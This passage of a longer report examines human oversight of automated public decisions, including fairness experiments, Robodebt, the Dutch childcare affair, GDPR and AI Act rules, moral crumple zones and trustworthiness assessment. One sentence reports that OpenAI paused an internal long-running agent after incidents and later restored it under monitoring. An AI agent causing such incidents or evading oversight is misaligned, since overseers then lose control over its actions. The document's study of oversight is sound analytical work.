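When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the automated decision 0.58 points less fair than the human one. When it explained what had caused the result, the gap shrank to 0.17 points. The combined estimates put an automated decision with that explanation about 0.64 points above a human decision without reasons. For a council that currently gives no reasons, explaining what caused each result might therefore improve perceived fairness more than returning the decisions to officials.

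An informative reason can still annoy people. In the daycare case, participants preferred the letter that told the mother there were no places at the centres she had chosen over the one that said she could have had a place if she had considered centres further from home. The second letter may have made it sound like her fault. In the refugee and university cases, participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of reason.

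The signature makes the remaining gap harder to interpret because it both showed participants that a human had decided and gave the applicant a person to hold responsible. Part of the advantage of human decisions might therefore come from naming someone responsible in the letter. An experiment could test this by adding a responsible manager's signature to the automated letters.

In the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues told some participants that Kim could object and submit more information, and others that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to decide again. Participants saw the procedure as clearly fairer with either option than with no appeal, and the two options did not differ significantly. Unsurprisingly, most of the improvement was in answers to the question about whether someone could correct the decision.

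Ratings of Kim's voice stayed low even when Kim could contest the initial decision, averaging −0.81 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.84 without an appeal. An appeal lets people speak only after the decision has gone against them. The kiosk users wanted a conversation beforehand as well, to describe their circumstances. For a tenant with an unusual lease, this could also prevent the mistake.

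### People who depend on the payment

Most experiments on public decisions ask people to imagine an applicant or a refugee. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) instead compared benefit claimants with non-claimants, in three studies with 3,249 participants in total.

In the first two studies, participants rated their preference between a public servant and a faster but less accurate AI, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The American study had 987 participants and a normal wait of eight weeks. The British study, about the country's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, had 1,462 participants and a normal wait of four weeks. For each week saved, American participants on average accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and British participants accepted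 5 points more.

Both groups accepted about 0.2 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in their wait. Britons seem twice as willing to give up accuracy per week saved because a week is twice as large a part of their normal wait. The figure was also 0.2 in the third study, a conjoint experiment in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems that varied in speed and accuracy. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the studies described the errors differently.

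Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. These differences are modest, so many claimants were more favourable to AI than the average non-claimant. In the conjoint experiment, claimants gave accuracy nearly the same weight as non-claimants did but gave speed only about half as much, although people who need the money might be expected to care more about getting it quickly.

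Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the British average was 45.4, slightly in favour of the human. This supports the first prediction about autonomy, that people are less willing to accept a decision made by an AI when performance is held constant. But the effect is small and comes from comparing an AI with a human. The conjoint experiment provides no further evidence for it because every option was an AI.

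Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that people could seek redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. Participants believed this, but it did not significantly affect their preference. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study, describes a slight increase in trust, which is more than the result supports. The result need not contradict the loan experiment. People may see an automated procedure as fairer when they know they can appeal, yet still not prefer it to an official, particularly if they assume they could appeal against the official's decision too.

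The researchers asked how each AI system would affect participants' trust in the government if it replaced public servants. The systems that people were least willing to let decide were also the ones they expected to damage their trust most, with correlations of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants. Accuracy losses were more strongly linked to this loss of trust than speed was.

British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 4.2 points, even when they could earn money for an accurate guess. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The researchers found no clear sign that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had claimed another benefit. A council that surveyed all its residents would mostly hear from people who don't receive rent support, and those people could not reliably say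 what the tenants who do receive it want.

Another weakness of general surveys as evidence about autonomy is that respondents may have different systems in mind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 Portuguese survey that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important sources of trust in AI in public administration. When answering, one respondent may have pictured a chatbot that gives opening hours, while another pictured a system that stops benefits. Comparing countries doesn't solve this, because a country with more autonomous systems may also have a more trusted government or better services.

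### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme used annual tax records. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

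Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, she would have had to disprove the debt herself, possibly with payslips from years earlier.

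The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone, and it later refunded money it had collected on such debts. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

The debts would have been just as wrong if an official had signed every demand but used the same averaged income. If officials had continued to ask employers for pay records, they would have found out when the woman earned her money. Collecting these missing facts was the most important human task that the scheme removed. Automation also let the government send far more demands than its staff could have investigated, so one bad rule harmed many people before the courts stopped it.

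The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used a risk model to select applications for checking. The officials who handled these files treated many parents as fraudsters because of small mistakes or missing documents and demanded the entire allowance back. Suppose a mother had received €12,000 and could not prove that she had paid €400 of her own share. Under a proportionate rule, she might have had to repay €400, but under the authority's strict reading of the law she could owe all €12,000.

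The affair harmed tens of thousands of families and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The state has since been compensating the parents.

The Dutch model had little autonomy over the final decision. Like the benefit office's first-year system, it selected files for review and left the decision to an official. But its selection mattered a great deal, partly because it treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. If the authority had selected files at random, fewer of the excessive demands would have fallen on parents without Dutch citizenship. Officials would still have made excessive demands, because the harsh rule determined how much parents lost.

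Other public bodies have since tried similar systems. According to the Max Planck Society, Amsterdam piloted a program called Smart Check that looked for possible welfare fraud. It replaced the random selection of applications for review.

We can't tell from Robodebt or the Dutch case how much a system's autonomy by itself reduces trust. An Australian who lost trust in the government after Robodebt might have done so because it demanded money she didn't owe, and a letter signed by an official could have made her just as angry. The Dutch case suggests that an AI can harm people even when a human makes the final decision.

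### Whether a human in the loop only reassures people

Keeping a human involved could make citizens trust a system more without improving its decisions. Aoki (2021) ran an online experiment on assuring the public that a human is involved. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, presents the experiment as evidence that this assurance matters for public trust. But the assurance can be true even when officials have little time to review decisions. The council could truthfully give it in its third year, when two officials have five days to object to four hundred decisions.

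Some evidence suggests that an explanation can improve people's view of a decision even when it tells them little. In the German letters, the statement that a decision followed the "applicable regulations" raised perceived fairness, although it told applicants nothing about their case. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two representative survey experiments in which 717 and 1,005 people used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police offer to citizens. Any kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may value the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

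In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, however, most of the benefit of human involvement depended on the human doing some work. Participants rated the human who usually relied on the algorithm 0.20 points fairer than full automation, and the human who always did her own analysis a further 0.36 points fairer. They could make this distinction only because the researchers told them how often the human analysed the case. Without such information, participants in the shortlist experiment by Kares and colleagues trusted the employee and the system together about as much as the employee alone.

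A claimant cannot see how long an official spent on her file, so a council that vaguely assures her of human review may gain the trust that a thorough review would deserve. She could then be worse off than if she had known the decision was automated, because she may be less likely to appeal if she believes someone has already read her lease.

Even a thorough official may not improve decisions as much as people expect. Of the four procedures, participants thought the most accurate was the one in which a human sees the algorithm's prediction and always adds her own analysis. But the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when the AI alone is better than the person, the two together do worse than the AI. In such cases, the belief in greater accuracy that makes the procedure seem fairer would be mistaken.

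Besides accuracy, another reason to want a human involved is to have a person consider the tenant's circumstances. An official who reads her file does this even if the error rate stays the same, but one who signs without reading it neither improves the decision nor considers her circumstances.

The experiments on citizens recorded people's reactions to described procedures or letters, so they could not measure whether human involvement made real decisions more accurate. A council could measure both accuracy and claimants' reactions by randomly sending some claims for help with rent to officials for a full review and letting the system decide the rest. It would need an independent check of the decisions in both groups, including those nobody appealed, and would have to ask claimants how fairly they thought the office had treated them. The comparison would show whether the review reduced wrong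 decisions or only reassured claimants.

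## Legal responsibility and the limits organisations set

A council may believe that an AI system decides rent support claims more accurately, on average, than its officials and still refuse to let it decide alone. The council remains answerable for every decision, a single fault in the system can affect hundreds of tenants, and the council may be unable to tell them why they lost their support. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it distrusts the system.

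### Why an organisation may refuse an accurate system

When an official wrongly stops a tenant's support, the official's manager can question her and make sure she does better. Nobody can hold the system responsible for the same mistake, but the council still owes the tenant a correct decision. *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) describes the attending physician as legally responsible for the diagnosis and the treatment plan. If a hospital let an AI diagnose alone, no physician would hold that responsibility for the diagnosis. But even when the AI only advises, the physician may have to answer for the effects of training data she doesn't control.

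A fault in a system can also repeat across many cases. Suppose a new rule on lodgers affects 200 claims, which could be decided by one system or split equally among twenty officials. Each official has a 5% chance, independently of the others, of misreading the rule and getting all ten of their claims wrong. The system has a 4% chance of getting all 200 wrong. On average, the system does slightly better, with 8 wrong decisions compared with 10 for the officials. But the officials have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting at least 60 claims wrong, because at least six of them would have to misread the rule.

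A council that could handle ten complaints but not 200 might reasonably prefer the officials. But 200 identical errors are easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and one software correction can prevent more of them. How much the repetition matters therefore depends on how quickly the council would find the fault and whether it could repay the tenants.

The council also needs reasons it can give to a tenant or a court. Ammeling and colleagues point out that a physician can exchange arguments with a colleague who disagrees, but not with a diagnostic system. She still has to justify the diagnosis to her patient, who needs to understand it before consenting to treatment. Human reasons are not always reliable either. For example, an official may refuse a claim on a hunch and then find a clause in the lease to justify the refusal. But the tenant can dispute that clause, which she can't do with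 an unexplained score.

An organisation can give an AI system partial authority. The council could let the system correct small payments but not stop them, and it could withdraw that permission if something went wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a long-running agent after incidents and later restored limited access with monitoring.

### How radiologists used three AI tools

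Radiology is a useful case because a physician still signs the report even when the AI is very good. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but the number of radiologists is still growing and may rise by 26% or more over the next three decades. This growth could reflect demand for scans, so it doesn't show that hospitals are limiting their use of AI because of responsibility.

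In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied the daily work of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at an AI tool's result, which came without an explanation.

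| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | CT scans with many layers and adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
| Radiologists' doubt before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Cases in which the AI disagreed | Most | Most | Most |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, and often revise the diagnosis | Look briefly and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep the diagnosis |

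The lung radiologists investigated the AI's results by zooming in on the area it had marked, changing the contrast, scrolling through the surrounding tissue and comparing older scans. In one case, the AI marked three possible nodules that the radiologist had not noticed. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When a technical fault kept another radiologist from getting the AI's results, she phoned a technician and put the case aside while she waited, then reluctantly wrote her report without them.

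The breast radiologists evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They dismissed as false alarms most of the areas that the AI marked. They also ignored the AI when it did not mark an area that worried them, and one said she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the AI had marked nothing. She would have had no other evidence to defend the decision. Ignoring the AI in these cases may have led to unnecessary tests. In one case, a radiologist ordered more images of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged from those images that the area was benign.

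The bone-age tool had matched radiologists in more than 95% of test cases, but only on whether a child's development was normal. At the hospital, its estimated age roughly agreed with the radiologist's in about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because two estimates can differ by a year and still fall within the normal range. The tool also gave ages in years and months, although the radiologists' textbook had only one-year steps. One radiologist said she wouldn't know what to answer if somebody asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months.

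Lebovitz and colleagues argue that if professionals don't connect the AI's results to their own knowledge, the arrangement is automation, even if it is called collaboration. That is true of a radiologist who accepts every result without reflection. But most of the breast and bone-age radiologists they describe ignored the AI and made decisions as they had before the hospital bought it. An organisation can't detect either problem by counting how many staff open the AI's results.

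Only one of the three departments investigated, and the reason is uncertain. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether the AI reduces doubt, how much time people have, and whether they have other tools for examining the case, but three departments are too few to separate these factors. The researchers also couldn't tell which department used its AI best, because they had no long-term data on the patients' health. The lung radiologists felt more certain after investigating, but they could still have been wrong. If they routinely adopt the AI's findings, they may also reproduce its errors.

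Lebovitz and colleagues think professionals might investigate more if a regulator required them to explain why they overrule an AI. This could have the opposite effect in a busy benefit office, where officials could save time by agreeing with the AI. A council could avoid that by asking for reasons on a random sample of files, whether or not the official agreed with the AI. *Critical Engagement* (2025) instead argues that designers should build medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it reaches its recommendations.

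### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

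Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". If a signature were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the system recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA.

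SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this and held that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the judgment. The first was based on a finding by the German court that referred the case that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The second was that people would lack protection if Article 22 did not apply to the score. The bank that formally makes the decision may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say that it made no decision.

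The credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The judgment did not make all credit scoring illegal. The court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden, where the case began, to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

On this reasoning, a system that only advises may still count as making the decision. If the benefit office were in the EU and its officials almost always stopped support when the system recommended it, the recommendation might count as the decision even in year two, when an official signs off each case. The argument about the missing protection is weaker here, however, because the council both runs the system and signs the decision, so it can't refer the tenant elsewhere for an explanation.

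It may also be hard to prove that an official draws strongly on a recommendation. Even if she nearly always agrees with the system, she may have reached the same conclusions from the payslips. Records of what she opened, or of what she decided before seeing the recommendation, would be better evidence.

### The British reform and the EU's AI Act

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take significant decisions by automated means on a wider range of legal grounds, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information.

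The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. This makes the rule harder to avoid by having an official simply sign the decision. The two officials in the council's third year could object to any of their four hundred pending decisions, but it seems doubtful that they are meaningfully involved in one they have never read. A claim that mentions a tenant's disability could also fall under the stricter limits even if her neighbour's claim does not. The council would then need different procedures for two tenants with the same rent and income.

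The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that use them. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists the main abilities the design should give these people, with an example for each.

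| Ability under Article 14 | Example in the benefit office |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Knowing that it often misjudges irregular income |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a confident recommendation can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of a false declaration |
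| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Continuing a payment that the system would stop |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halting all decisions after a faulty update |

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. It must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

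These articles do not generally require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 requires oversight that fits the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The fully automated office of year four might therefore satisfy it with trained supervisors, weekly audits and a working stop switch, although the GDPR would still restrict its individual decisions. Neither article limits the number of files per official, so a council could train its staff well and still give them too little time to use their training.

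Organisations do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those for benefits, hiring or credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The GDPR's restrictions apply in the meantime.

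### Whether people can do what the rules require

Legally requiring an organisation to appoint an overseer doesn't ensure that the overseer will notice errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and identified two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without addressing their problems.

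Green's first objection applies differently to different rules. A ban on solely automated decisions can lead an agency to add a person who does very little. Officials who are allowed to override the algorithm may do so in the wrong cases, replacing good recommendations with worse decisions. Rules that require "meaningful" oversight face the problem that people tend to follow automated advice even when they are supposed to question it. Telling officials about automation bias, as the AI Act envisages, doesn't guarantee that they can avoid it.

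The second objection would matter even if oversight did some good. Suppose a council's auditors find that its system wrongly stops support for many self-employed tenants. The council would probably have to repair or abandon the system if no official were involved, but otherwise it can keep the system unchanged and reply that an official checks every recommendation. If she catches a third of the errors, tenants are better off than with the system alone but worse off than if the council had repaired it. Green also warns that oversight policies shift responsibility from the agencies and companies behind an algorithm to the person who operates it.

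Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could introduce the system only after democratic approval. For the benefit office, the evidence could come from a trial with planted errors and a realistic caseload.

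This proposal moves the difficulty to another group without removing it. Councillors may be no better at judging a statistical trial than officials are at spotting a wrong recommendation, and they may want the savings. But they would judge the system once, with time to ask for outside advice, whereas the official has to judge it sixty times a day. The lung radiologists' experience also suggests that Green's first objection does not hold everywhere, since they examined the AI's results case by case and regularly overruled it. They had years of training and rich evidence, and were willing to take the extra time.

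Human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). It appears in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation. Spatola calls the idea intuitive and politically reassuring but doubts that it keeps anyone accountable.

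### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning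 returned. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

The French investigators named several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, the certified software worked correctly in an accident like this one, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system to blame.

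She finds a similar pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters that set off the accident.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

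These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish chose well-known accidents and studied mainly how the American media and public assigned blame, which can differ from legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. By the time the public learned of the overdoses, months of investigation had made the fault clear, and the technicians could not have seen the malfunction on their screens. An operator can also deserve some of the blame. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash.

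A benefit office could produce a moral crumple zone without a dramatic accident. If the third-year system wrongly stops a family's support, the records will show that an official had five days to object and didn't, but may omit the two hundred other decisions she had to check that week. Article 26 could make her position worse, because it requires the council to assign oversight to particular people. It could also protect her, because she could point out that the council had failed to give her the competence, authority or support the article also requires.

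### Oversight as a way to appeal

The best reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A tenant needs someone who can listen to her, change the decision and explain it, and a court or a newspaper needs someone to question. Elish herself accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. An official could serve these purposes without ever noticing an error on her own.

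Appeals are also a much easier way to find errors than routine checking. Suppose the system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. An official who spends six minutes on each file needs 100 hours to check them all, or ten hours per error even if she finds every one. If six of the ten wronged tenants appeal, along with fourteen whose decisions were correct, she can check these twenty files in two hours, or twenty minutes per error. The tenants may also provide facts missing from the file, such as an explanation of an unusual lease.

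This advantage depends on how the appeal works. If payments stop at once and an appeal takes three months, a tenant may lose her home before she wins. Robodebt showed how unfair it can be to make people disprove an automated decision. The reviewer also needs the authority and time to overrule the system, or the tenant will only get the same decision again.

Making the official who signs a decision answerable for everything that went into it would recreate the problem Elish describes. Ammeling and colleagues suggest defining each person's responsibilities before anyone uses the system. In the benefit office, the official could answer for how she handled the appeal, the manager for how many files she had to handle, and the council for choosing the system and continuing to use it.

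Much of Green's argument holds despite this reply. He does not want governments simply to abandon human oversight, and a right of appeal does not justify introducing a system that makes too many mistakes. In the example, four of the ten wronged tenants never appealed. They may have trusted the letter, lacked the confidence to dispute it or not noticed the error. To find such mistakes, the council would have to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

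## Trustworthiness by design: requirements and assessment

Oversight and appeals mostly correct an AI system's mistakes after it has made them. Trustworthiness by design means building and assessing a system against requirements such as fairness, robustness and transparency from the start, so that people have good reason to trust it. In the benefit office, the council would set the requirements, the supplier would build the system to meet them, and independent testers would measure how well it did so. The council would then show the results to officials and tenants, who could decide how far to trust the system.

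The reasoning is sensible, but each step can fail. The testers may measure the wrong property, as happened with the bone-age tool that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. It tested well, but the tests did not cover the exact ages it gave. Even if the council's tests are sound, they may change nobody's mind, because tenants never hear of them or don't believe them.

### The EU's seven requirements

The best-known European specification comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to advise it. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented its final guidelines in April 2019. Under the guidelines, which the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet the seven requirements in the table.

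| Requirement | What it covers | A question for the benefit office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Informed human decisions and proper supervision | Can someone stop a wrong cut before the rent is due? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability, security and a fallback plan | Who pays the tenants if the system fails on the last day of the month? |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality and legitimate access | Which bank records may the system read? |
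| Transparency | Traceable decisions, suitable explanations and openness about the use of AI | Does the tenant know that an AI assessed her claim, and why it failed? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility and involving those affected | Does the system wrongly refuse some groups more often than others? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society, future generations and the environment | Do fewer people claim money they are entitled to? |
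| Accountability | Audits, responsibility and redress | Does a tenant who wins an appeal get her money back? |

Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the first requirement does not oblige an official to sign every decision. The guidelines also allow "human-on-the-loop" arrangements, in which people monitor a system that runs by itself.

The expert group also drew up a checklist. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Developers and organisations that use AI can assess their own systems with it. *Trustworthy AI Lab*, a page of the National Technical University of Athens, describes an example in which researchers assessed a digital assistant for manufacturing and received a score and recommendations from the list's web application.

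Using the list is voluntary. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the guidelines the backbone of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness, but the Act only encourages providers of high-risk systems to adopt additional requirements inspired by the guidelines.

An organisation that assesses itself also has to decide what counts as good enough. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes a question from the 2019 checklist about whether developers can measure if their system is "making an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". The question sets no limit, and a checklist that covers both cancer scans and music recommendations could hardly set one, but the council needs a number to test its system.

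### Two requirements as tests

For technical robustness, the council might require that the system wrongly refuse support in no more than 2% of claims. Auditors who already know the rules decide a random sample of 500 claims again and find 5 wrongful refusals. That is 1%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the system may still exceed the limit. If they check 2,000 claims and find 20 wrongful refusals, the estimate is again 1%, but the interval narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%, so the system passes.

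Robustness also means that irrelevant changes to the input shouldn't affect the decision. The auditors could rescan the documents from 1,000 claims at a lower quality and count how many decisions change. If the council allows 10 changed decisions and the auditors find 30, the system fails. They also need to run the accuracy test, because a system that refused every claim would pass this one.

For fairness, the auditors divide the same 2,000 claims by type of income.

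| | Salaried | Self-employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 1,600 | 400 |
| Claimants entitled to support | 1,200 | 200 |
| Entitled claimants whom the system refused | 6 | 14 |
| Share of entitled claimants refused | 0.5% | 7% |

An entitled tenant is fourteen times as likely to lose her support if she is self-employed. If the council allows a gap of two percentage points between the groups, the system fails by a wide margin, although it passed the accuracy test on the same claims. This standard, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, requires that people who qualify have the same chance of a favourable decision whichever group they belong to. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires the system to pay the same share of those who do not qualify in each group.

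Both tests depend on the auditors correctly judging who was entitled and on someone choosing which groups to compare. If nobody thinks to compare tenants with and without a written lease, the audit will miss any gap between them. Other requirements are harder to measure. The council can measure part of accountability by counting how many successful appellants get their money back within two weeks, but that count does not show whether the right person takes responsibility.

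### THEMIS 5.0

The EU-funded project THEMIS 5.0 (October 2023 to September 2026) tried to turn such requirements into tools for hybrid decision support, with pilots planned in health care, the media and ports. Few tools existed to evaluate AI trustworthiness or help non-experts understand AI decisions, according to *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, an interim report in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

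Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, describe the method in four stages:

1. **Identify.** Developers, lawyers, managers and users record what the system is for, which data and models it uses, and what could go wrong. They also choose measures for each property that matters.
2. **Assess.** The measured performance and the risks together produce an overall assessment.
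3. **Explore.** The process searches known techniques for changes that would improve the assessment, such as rebalancing the training data to reduce bias.
4. **Enhance.** The organisation picks a change, makes it and goes on monitoring the system.

Fikardos and colleagues consulted 22 experts on the method and then used it to analyse AI systems at a port, a media organisation and a hospital. The port predicted time series from tables of data, the media organisation used language models to detect disinformation, and the hospital used several models, including image classifiers, in planning treatment.

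The platform begins with its Persona Analyser, a conversational agent that uses everyday examples to find out how a user ranks fairness, accuracy and robustness. *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*, by ATC, the company that developed the tool, reports that non-technical users often struggle to understand the trade-offs and so can't confidently say which improvements they want. An official might well rank fairness first without knowing that this could mean more wrongful payments. Her profile would then be a poor guide to what she would choose if she knew the consequences.

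Other components assess the system. In a later account of the project, Ruston McAleer and Borotis explain that the tools can estimate accuracy for all cases together, for a group of cases and for a single case. The single-case estimate is the most useful to an official deciding one case. If it is low for a tenant with an unusual lease, the official has a reason to read the lease. The estimate can also be wrong, particularly if the system has little data on similar leases.

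A model is robust if it remains stable when conditions change. For fairness, the project was developing an evaluator that explains gaps between groups as well as measuring them, so that users can see whether a gap comes from the data, the model or the context. Clinicians in particular wanted to distinguish algorithmic bias from real medical differences between patients.

A separate tool, Spyderisk, models risks that arise from interactions between models, data and surroundings. Suppose the benefit office's payroll records arrive a month late. A tenant who has just lost her job still appears to earn a salary, so the system stops her support. The model may have done well in every test because the testers used complete records. Fikardos and colleagues define a risk by its probability and the size of its consequences, so the council could compare this fault with others. If late records affect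 5 tenants a month and a crash that delays 500 payments has a 1% chance of happening each month, both harm 5 tenants a month on average. But a count of tenants does not show that late records harm people who have just lost their income.

The platform's suggestions for improvement depend on how it combines its measures. Fikardos and colleagues define an acceptable change as one that improves the overall assessment. A change might raise accuracy from 95% to 97% but widen the fairness gap from two points to five. Whether that is an improvement depends on the weights given to accuracy and fairness, which someone has to set. THEMIS planned a component to support such trade-offs. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF worked on adjusting the balance between human and AI involvement to the risks of each situation.

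Professionals' priorities seem to depend on when or how the project consulted them. Fikardos and colleagues report that the port was mostly interested in fairness and explainability. Ruston McAleer and Borotis write that port operators emphasised robustness, though they also worried about preferential treatment of certain ships or companies. Journalists mentioned differences in accuracy between languages, which concern both accuracy and fairness. A profile that sorts people by a single top priority could easily miss these overlapping concerns.

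The interim report puts the number of participants in the project's co-creation activities at over 270 in one place and 188 in another, both across eight countries, and does not explain the difference. The lower figure may exclude some workshops or count repeat participants only once, but this is speculation.

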